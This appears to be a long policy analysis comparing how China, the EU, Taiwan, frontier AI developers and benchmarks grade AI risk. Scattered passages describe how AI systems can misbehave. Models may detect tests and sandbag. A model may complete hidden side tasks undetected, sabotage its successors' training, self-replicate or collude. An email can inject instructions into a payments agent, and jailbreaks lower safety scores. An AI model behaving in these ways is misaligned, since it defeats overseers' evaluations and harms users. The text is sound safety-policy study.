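An industry guide from June 2026 also uses five levels, but in the opposite direction. It grades assistant agents by how well they resist attacks, from L1 for the weakest to L5 for the strongest. A buyer who confuses the two scales could mistake an L5 assistant for a dangerous one. According to Xinhua's account of the assistant-agent guide (2026), users should choose a level that suits the risk of their setting. For financial services, the guide also requires human review of operations that move money. It also recommends a trustworthy store of knowledge for assistants. Xinhua, which helped edit the guide, has an interest in this recommendation because it promotes its own news archive for that purpose.

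### How guidance becomes an obligation

The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can use it as a measuring stick when they examine a company (Hangzhou Net, *News 1+1* transcript, 2026). In a longer version of the interview, Wen added that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk (Huaqiao Net, 2026).

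The legal force of the other documents varies:

| Document | Force |
|---|---|
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance |
| Practice guide, draft of January 2026 | Guidance |
| Grading standard, draft of July 2026 | Expected to be a recommended standard, with a number that begins "GB/T" |
| Labels for AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025 | Mandatory standard |
| Cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws; 2023 rules on generative AI services | Binding |

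A recommended standard can still become hard to avoid. The law may require a company to protect personal information without specifying how, and regulators then use the standard as a technical benchmark. A company that ignores the standard risks breaking the underlying law. Serious breaches of the personal information law can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover, according to China Briefing. State-owned companies may also require compliance in their tenders before any regulator does. TC260 has already asked for help drafting security documents for finance, health care and broadcasting, where authorities could attach specific duties to each level.

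China moved quickly after version 1.0 of the framework. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards four months later, and that rules on labelling AI-generated content were in force by the following autumn. They compare the framework to the voluntary risk management guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, but expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much sooner.

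Courts may also give the grades some weight. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a Supreme People's Court opinion on generative AI software. Under the opinion, a provider is liable for harm only if the court finds it at fault. According to the official commentary, the developer's and provider's duty of care grows relative to the user's as the system becomes more autonomous. A recommended standard would not bind judges, but a company that gave a payments agent a low grade and skipped the stronger safeguards would probably struggle to show that it had taken care.

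Because blame is hard to assign when an AI system fails, the practice guide encourages companies to arrange help in advance for people who suffer severe physical harm, and to provide it immediately, without waiting for anyone to establish fault.

### Outside views

An engineer could follow many of the safeguards in version 2.0 of the framework, but TC260 still had to write a separate standard before anyone could grade an application consistently. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first version a declaration and the second an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures for the stages of an application's life. Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, call the grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic".

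The Carnegie researchers expect the Communist Party to keep putting control of politically sensitive content first, as it has in China's binding AI rules so far. Regulators with limited staff have to choose what to check, so a company may feel more pressure over a chatbot's political answers than over its medical ones, even if both have the same formal risk level.

They are difficult to check in any case. Sheehan and Singer wrote in 2025 that China's standards were immature and that its testing of the most advanced models lagged behind America's. In China National Radio's report on the priorities of version 3.0 (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, calls for regular professional tests to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards. Another official describes a system in which companies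 assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators check a selection. Without the tests that Wang wants, an outside body will have little evidence with which to correct a hospital's estimate of the likelihood of a hidden backdoor.

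## How do the European Union and Taiwan grade AI risks?

China plans to give each AI application one of five levels. The European Union's AI Act has two separate scales, one for uses of AI systems and one for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates systems by their risks and models by their capabilities. Taiwan's July 2026 framework has a single test of whether a use could do serious harm.

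### The European scale for uses

The Act, whose official text is on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, sorts uses into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Reading employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell or use the system for this |
| High-risk | Ranking job applicants, scoring people's credit | Testing, documentation, human oversight |
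| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must learn that they are dealing with AI or its output |
| The rest | Spam filters | Almost no duties under the Act |

These are not quite levels, because one system can belong to two groups. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and its provider must also make sure that applicants know they are talking to a machine. (The provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name.)

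An AI system can enter the high-risk group in two ways. It may be a product that the law requires an outside body to assess, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. Or its use may be on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply these tests. The guidelines are not binding, and the final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines*.

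For the listed uses, the grade depends on what the provider intends the system to do, judging by its instructions, contracts and advertising. It does not require an estimate of how likely or severe the harm would be. If a company sells an assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements showed recruiters using the assistant to choose candidates.

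A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk group if the system only does one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has finished, look for patterns in past decisions, or prepare material for an assessment. The Commission's examples for hiring show where the line falls:

| Tool | Class in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | It has no part in choosing anyone |
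| Checks a lawyer's membership number against the official register | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
| Writes a job description from the recruiter's list of qualifications | Exempt | The recruiter has already set the requirements |
| Decides which qualifications a job needs | High-risk | It affects who can get the job |
| Ranks applicants, with a recruiter free to overrule it | High-risk | The recruiter relies mainly on the ranking |
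| Suggests improvements to an applicant's own CV | Outside the listed use | The applicant controls it, not the employer |

A system that profiles people, using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their performance or reliability, never qualifies for the exemption. A provider also cannot qualify by splitting a ranking tool into small, harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would assess the parts together. It applies the same rule to agents that work through linked actions. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, but they must document their reasons and register the system. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

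The list of uses leaves out some dangerous applications. For example, it does not include an agent that reads invoices and pays suppliers, even if a stranger's email could trick the agent into paying a criminal. The grade does not depend on an agent's permissions or on how many strangers can reach it. Other European laws, such as those on data protection and product cybersecurity, may still apply.

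### The European scale for models

General-purpose models are either ordinary or have systemic risk. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common estimate for language models is:

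operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the number of tokens would raise this to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is easy to check before a model is finished, but it measures the computation used in training, not the model's abilities. A developer with better data or methods can build an equally capable model with fewer operations. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. If a model is above the threshold, its provider can argue that it is an exception. Developers' own policies instead set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities.

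Providers of ordinary models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model openly are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including against attack, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

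A product is graded separately from the model it is built on. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if its model is ordinary, and a spam filter does not become high-risk just because it uses one of the most advanced models.

### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out that the duties already in force continued. The timetable is now this:

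| Rules | Start |
|---|---|
| Most prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026; generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual images of real people without consent, and for child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
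| High-risk uses on the list | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products and safety components | 2 August 2028 |

Ranking job applicants is thus a high-risk use that does not yet have to meet any of the high-risk requirements. A provider that lawfully sells the first copy of a tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling it afterwards without meeting those requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. This exemption gives companies a reason to launch early. It also raises the question of whether switching a tool to a new language model counts as a significant design change.

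### One model in a hiring tool

Suppose a software company builds a tool on another developer's general-purpose model. The tool compares CVs with a job description and ranks the applicants, and a private retail chain uses it to fill warehouse jobs. The main duties under the Act are these:

| Organisation | Now | From 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's provider | The duties for general-purpose models, including information for the software company | A written agreement with the software company on information, technical access and help |
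| Tool's provider | Helping its staff to understand AI | Risk management, suitable data, technical records, tests of accuracy and security, a design that people can oversee, registration |
| Retail chain | Helping its staff to understand AI | Following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the tool, monitoring it, keeping logs, informing workers and applicants |

The model's developer, the software company and the retail chain could all do what the Act requires and still miss a bias. Suppose the model tends to rank people with career gaps slightly lower. The developer looks for systemic risks, such as help with large cyberattacks, and may never test the model on CVs. The software company tests the finished tool, but mostly on applications for office jobs, where few applicants have gaps, while many of the warehouse applicants do. Only the retail chain sees who gets hired,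 but it has no duty to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it, because that duty does not cover ordinary private employers.

A city council that used the same tool would have to make such an assessment. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method that the Commission has given to EU-funded AI researchers. The method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights, so a council using it could not offset serious discrimination with a good result on privacy.

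The bias could also appear when the developer updates the model. The written agreement could require a warning, but the two companies have to settle the details themselves. The Commission's AI Office supervises the model, while a national authority normally supervises another company's tool. If one corporate group made the model and the tool, the AI Office would usually supervise both.

The retail chain could end up with far more duties if its staff paste CVs into a general chatbot instead of using the tool. If the chatbot's provider has clearly excluded hiring, the chain is changing the system's purpose and may become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need to carry out the tests and keep the technical records, despite knowing less about the system than the chatbot's provider. Under the July amendment, a provider that has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk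 one doesn't have to cooperate or hand over documentation.

These examples involve only two or three organisations. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) finds that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. For instance, a separate company might supply the training CVs, and a consultant might write the tool's instructions.

### Taiwan's yes-or-no test

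Taiwan makes regulators responsible for grading AI risks. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*, published on 7 July 2026, gives the authorities for fields such as finance and medicine a common procedure for grading the risks of civilian uses of AI. It affects companies only through the rules those authorities make. Focus Taiwan reports that ministries have until January 2028 to write rules and guidelines for their fields.

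A regulator starts by describing a particular use, the technology and the people it affects. It then checks the use against 20 types of risk:

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Technical flaws of the system | Security flaws and attacks; lack of transparency; behaviour that departs from human intentions; dangerous capabilities; privacy violations; infringement of intellectual property; discrimination; false information |
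| Operation and human interaction after deployment | Over-reliance; loss of human autonomy; illegal content; fraud and deepfakes; use in cyberattacks; agents that exceed their authority |
| Social and environmental effects | Unbalanced competition between companies and countries; concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; damage to the value of human creative work; environmental harm; manipulation of public opinion |

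The groups resemble internal, application and derivative risk, but the boundaries differ. Taiwan classifies attacks that steal data as technical flaws, so the Copilot email flaw belongs in the same group as wrong drug advice. The second group includes the case of the nurse who stops checking a chatbot's answers.

For each risk, the regulator then asks whether the use could seriously harm national security, fundamental rights, life, property, social order or the natural environment. One "yes" makes the use high-risk. The harm only has to be possible, and the regulator must ignore existing laws, administrative measures and technical safeguards. The regulator can also answer "hard to judge yet", but must then monitor the use and reassess it in the next review.

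The hiring tool would get a "yes", because the ministry lists systematic discrimination in recruitment as an example of serious harm to fundamental rights. The regulator would then judge whether existing measures deal with the problem fully, partly, poorly or not at all. If employment law covered it only partly, the regulator could add a requirement such as outside audits. For any high-risk use, the regulator must also require warnings, make clear who is liable and set up a system of redress, compensation or insurance.

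The regulator must consider the drawbacks of not using AI, such as worse services, when it chooses which measures to take, but not when it decides whether the use is high-risk.

### Two scales or one

The best argument for a separate scale for models is that some tests need to be done only once. Thousands of companies may build on the same model, and few of them could test whether it helps people make weapons. Its developer can, and the European scale makes the developer responsible even before anyone puts the model to a high-risk use. In Taiwan, "dangerous capabilities" is one of the 20 types, so the regulators for finance, medicine and transport may each have to judge the same model's ability to deceive people.

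A single scale is better for identifying dangers that come from a model and its application together. The payments agent is not on the European list of uses, and the tests of its model need not cover what happens when someone connects the model to a bank account. Taiwan's examples of serious harm include an agent that makes unauthorised financial transactions and causes large losses, so a regulator there would probably grade the payments agent high-risk.

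### Several grades or a yes-or-no answer

A yes-or-no test suits a law that has to settle whether a duty applies, because it leaves only one boundary to dispute, unlike a scale with several levels. The European category of high-risk uses also works this way, but it uses a fixed list instead of Taiwan's open question. Companies can check a list in advance, while an open question can cover uses that legislators didn't foresee.

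However, the open question may cover too much. Taiwan's examples also include false public health information that leads to deaths. Almost any popular chatbot could produce such information, so a strict regulator might classify them all as high-risk, while another might require a more realistic path to harm. The test also does not distinguish a one-in-ten chance of harm from a one-in-a-million chance.

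Several grades would show that difference and help a regulator with forty high-risk uses decide where to begin. But they also require estimates of likelihood that assessors often cannot support. Taiwan's rating of existing measures partly substitutes for several grades, since regulators use it to set priorities. A serious risk that no law covers would come before one that the law already controls well.

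### Before or after safeguards

The European Union, like Taiwan, disregards most safeguards when deciding whether a system is high-risk. The Commission would not let a provider avoid the high-risk category by having a recruiter review every ranking, because the law already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If the review lowered the grade, the law would no longer require it, and the provider could then drop it.

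This approach gives a carefully protected tool the same grade as a poorly protected one. The grade therefore does not help an employer choose between them, and a provider cannot improve it by adding protection. Taiwan's form handles this problem well by recording the possible harm and the strength of existing measures in separate columns. But those measures are mainly laws and administrative rules, so an employer would still need a similar record for each product.

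Both Taiwan and the European Union consider safeguards when deciding what to ban. Taiwan's regulators are to restrict or prohibit a harmful use only if current technology cannot manage its risk. The European Union's new ban on sexual images covers systems made to produce them, as well as other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. Without this condition about safeguards, the ban could have removed many ordinary image generators from the market.

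The condition makes a system's legality depend on how well its safeguards work, which can change after release. If users find a way around an image generator's filters and share the method online, the provider has to be able to fix the problem, and a pre-release test would no longer be enough to show that the system is legal.

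## How is a model graded on its own?

The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used enough computation. Companies that build the most advanced models grade them by what they can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies.

The capability thresholds in these policies cover the kind of catastrophic risk that Jia and colleagues left out of their DREAD table. Testers ask, for example, whether a model could help a science graduate make a chemical weapon.

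### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, updated its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to version 3.4 in July. Anthropic abbreviates the first two thresholds as CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Safeguards Anthropic plans |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain weapons that could do catastrophic damage, and use them | Software that blocks dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, a constant search for jailbreaks, security controls |
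| New chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses; advice to governments on early detection |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Regular public reports on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
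| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of the model's behaviour, ambitious security projects, outside review |

A misaligned model has aims or behaviour that differ from what its developers intended. The threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on the application, because it covers only models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

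The threshold for automated research needs a definition of "double the pace". Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. At double the pace, one year brings two years' progress, which is an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), not 18-fold (2 × 9).

Anthropic's earlier policy promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The third version, in effect from February 2026, separates Anthropic's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if its competitors do not. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

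### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI uses two levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could create new routes without precedent. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies the levels to three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
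| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training to create known threats | Helps experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

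*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, reports that a High grade in any of these areas requires protection against theft of the model. A High grade in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misuse before public release. A Critical grade requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model, but according to the analysis, the framework did not yet specify those safeguards.

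That gap became more pressing in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard, because a model can meet it without anyone proving that it has those capabilities.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, uses critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) defined the level for manipulation as an ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, to the point of severe harm. The company uses early-warning tests to check whether a model is approaching a level, then analyses the model's capabilities more widely and decides whether the risk is acceptable.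 If a model reaches a level, the company reviews a detailed argument that the safeguards are good enough before releasing the model.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a second kind of level, called a tracked capability level, in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, welcomes these levels and a stricter security standard, but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

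OpenAI, by contrast, handles persuasion outside its framework, through its rules on model behaviour and political campaigning. A persuasive model could therefore reach a threshold under Google DeepMind's framework but receive no grade for persuasion under OpenAI's. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, criticises OpenAI's approach more broadly because it covers only dangers that someone has already named and can measure.

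### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, wrote a framework with earlier warnings. The laboratory applied it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The framework has three zones, separated by a yellow line, which is an early warning sign, and a red line, which nobody should cross. Developers can release a model in the green zone as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, they need stronger safeguards and controlled release. In the red zone, they have to suspend development, release or both.

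The laboratory tested models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for deception or self-replication. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled research. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

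These findings date from July 2025 and describe older models. The laboratory's February update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models in five areas. It did not cover biology and chemistry, or collusion, so the area with the least certain grade was not graded again.

The framework is useful for assessing the model and its application together because it identifies risks from the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the ability that makes the harm possible. An assessor who follows it has to explain who would misuse a dangerous ability and where.

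### Could Claude Mythos 5.2 replace a weapons expert?

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 after deciding that it fell short of CB-2. To reach that grade, it had people use the model on two demanding scientific tasks, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from Anthropic's system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model:

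| Result | Bearing on the grade |
|---|---|
| 13 of 16 people on the bacteriophage task and 14 of 16 on the rare-earth task said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model | Towards CB-2 |
| Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 | Towards CB-2 |
| No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Against |
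| The model overrated small variations on existing work and cited literature that was barely relevant | Against |
| Teams had serious trouble with the product and its tools | Unclear |

The model was fast and had broad knowledge, but had poor judgment about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. CB-2 is about replacing a rare expert, and judgment is a large part of what such an expert contributes, so the grade seems reasonable. The evidence has limits, though, because the participants were estimating what they could have done without the model. Given the trouble with the tools, the same model might also have produced better results in a better product.

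Mowshowitz agrees with the grade but wants to know what score would have changed it. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold. If each new model does slightly better than the last, a developer without a fixed cut-off can keep concluding that the latest improvement was too small to matter.

In June Anthropic had already called this grade "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-funded attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reached the same judgment "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, called for new CB-2 tests, more trials with people and independent risk assessments. As far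 as the reviewers knew, the newest automated CB-2 test dated from May.

Anthropic also revised its threshold definition for new weapons in version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May, two weeks before the release of Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording covers only models that substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other ways of helping someone develop a weapon. The timing does not show that Anthropic wanted to avoid a higher grade. But "below CB-2" in June did not mean quite the same as "below the threshold" in April, so comparing the two grades requires checking both definitions.

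### A dispute over the pace of research

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, and Mowshowitz rejects that grade. The threshold is a speedup of AI research by a factor of 2. A few days before the decision, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

The two numbers may not measure the same thing. Anthropic's threshold refers to how fast AI capabilities improve, relative to the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic warns in its policy that researchers who work twice as fast may not make twice the progress, because they may still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments. Even so, an estimate with a central value just below the threshold and an upper end well above it only weakly supports a firm "no".

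Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. If a model crosses this threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information, the policy requires an outside review. Otherwise, the review is mostly voluntary, although a trust that helps govern the company can demand one. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve the report, so the people who decide the grade also largely decide whether the strictest form of outside review applies.

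### When the model suspects a test

Many of these grades assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. TC260's framework already cites models that detected a test and deliberately did worse. This behavior, called sandbagging, could make a model seem less able to help with a weapon than it is.

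Developers can partly check whether a model's test results understate its abilities. They test a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals aren't mistaken for a lack of skill. They also examine the model's internal workings and monitor its everyday use inside the company. Anthropic found no sandbagging or long-term strategic deception when it monitored Mythos 5.1. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. The company called this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. These skills also make its clean monitoring record less reassuring than it would be for a less skilful model.

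The August report raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The September system card attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests, not to the planned alignment tests.

Some tests have also become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary, describes the best task-based tests of AI research as saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for the tests to distinguish a better one. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run campaigns to influence people. The helpful-only version scored in the range for a harmful manipulation threshold, but the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated, so Anthropic called the result inconclusive. A developer with an inconclusive result still has to decide whether to add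 a safeguard.

### Grading by benchmark

A benchmark gives every model the same questions and counts the bad answers. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, does this for everyday harms as well as catastrophic ones. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, has twelve hazard categories:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; weapons of mass destruction |
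| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes; hate; privacy; intellectual property; defamation |
| Dependent on context | Sexual content; specialised advice on subjects such as health, law, finance and elections |

MLCommons wrote 12,000 practice prompts that developers can see and another 12,000 that it keeps secret for the official test, so that nobody can train a model on the answers. Software built from several language models judges whether each response breaks the rules. The grade depends mostly on a comparison with a reference built from freely available models. If the reference broke the rules in 2 per cent of its answers, the grades would be these:

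| Grade | Rule | Failure rate in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1 per cent | Below 0.1 per cent |
| Very good | Less than half the reference's rate | 0.1 to 1 per cent |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's rate | 1 to 3 per cent |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 3 to 6 per cent |
| Poor | More than 3 times | Above 6 per cent |

The grade is easy to repeat and hard to dispute, unlike a judgment about CB-2. It also depends on the chosen reference. If MLCommons switched to a reference that failed only 1 per cent of the time, a model with a failure rate of 2 per cent would drop from good to fair even if its answers stayed the same.

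A good grade may also be weak evidence of accuracy. On health questions, AILuminate mainly checks whether an answer tells the user to consult a professional and whether it calls something safe that isn't. A chatbot could pass after giving the wrong interval between two drugs, as long as it also told the user to consult a professional.

The ordinary prompts contain no jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. In October 2025 MLCommons published an early version (0.5) of a jailbreak benchmark, which compared models' answers with and without common jailbreaks. With jailbreaks, safety scores fell by an average of about 20 percentage points for text models and about 25 for models that also read images. Some members of the public will try these tricks, so an organisation that opens a chatbot to them should expect more failures than the ordinary grade indicates.

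### One model, two products

Anthropic's recent releases show how much an application can change the risk from a single model. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to partners because of the model's capabilities. In June it released a new model in two forms, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to everyone, with safeguards that passed queries on some risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure.

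Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same weights. But on cyber tasks Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because its safeguards sent most of that work to Opus 4.8. A grade for what a user can do with the product would therefore put Fable 5 well below Mythos 5, even though a grade for the weights alone would be the same for both.

Such a grade can also change after release. Fable 5's safeguards blocked many harmless questions from biologists, and in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The model still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. By November, organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity could apply for the less restricted version through verification programmes (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable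 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

Safeguards can also be missing without anyone noticing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an eleven-month gap in which Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover 133 million exchanges between its contractors and the models. The models' abilities had not changed, but the company had to revise its February risk assessment because it had counted a safeguard that part of the traffic did not have.

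### Should anyone grade a model by itself?

The strongest reason to grade a model on its own is that its abilities stay with it wherever it runs. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, remove the safety training and run the model without filters, and the developer cannot recall the weights. A grade that assumed the original safeguards would then no longer apply. Closed models can also lose their safeguards if someone steals the weights, so Anthropic's policy treats theft as a route to harm alongside ordinary use.

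A model's abilities are worth grading even though an ability alone is not a harm. A developer that publishes weights cannot inspect the laboratories of everyone who downloads them, so the model's abilities are the only part of the risk it can still measure and control. Someone who wants to make a weapon also needs materials, equipment, money and time, and a model cannot supply all of these. This is why the Shanghai framework also covers the environment and the source of the threat.

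One argument against grading a model on its own is that the grade can miss harm from ordinary products. None of Anthropic's thresholds covers a chatbot that gives the wrong interval between two drugs, and a model far below CB-1 could make this mistake every day. A good score also doesn't rule out danger from attacks. Retraining the model did little to protect the payments agent, because an attacker could send more email.

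Defenders of model grades can reply that they never intended the grades to replace a test of the product. If the developer has tested properly for dangers such as weapons, a hospital can spend its time checking drug advice. But the hospital has to know which dangers the developer tested for, because "low risk" in a system card may refer to sabotage or automated research rather than medicine.

Nobody can test a model by itself, because every test gives it some instructions, tools and time. Testers who tried Mythos 5.2 on the bacteriophage and rare-earth tasks had trouble with their software, so their results reflected both the model and that software. Testers can reduce this problem by using the best tools they have, but a company could later connect the same model to better laboratory software and give it an ability that the test missed. The published grade would then be too low, even though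 the weights had not changed.

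## Which risks do not fit the two dimensions?

Researchers and governments that divide AI risks into internal and application risks disagree about which risks belong in each category. Jia and colleagues count poisoned training data as an application risk because an outsider planted it. China's standards committee, TC260, counts it as an internal risk, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs lists it among the system's own technical flaws. They also disagree about several other risks, including agents that break rules without being attacked.

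### Five risks in three lists

Taiwan separates technical flaws of the system from problems after deployment, which roughly match internal and application risks. The three lists place the same five risks as follows:

| Risk | Jia and colleagues | TC260, version 3.0 | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Application | Internal | Technical flaw |
| Hostile instruction in the input | Application | Internal | Technical flaw |
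| Leak of personal data | Both | Internal, but application if an agent's memory leaks | Technical flaw, but also a problem after deployment if the output is illegal |
| False answer | Internal | Internal | Technical flaw |
| Agent exceeds its authority without an attacker | Internal by definition, though none of the 28 types describes it | Both | Problem after deployment |

They agree only about false answers, and even there TC260 makes an exception. If a robot acts on a false conclusion and injures someone, TC260 lists this under application risk.

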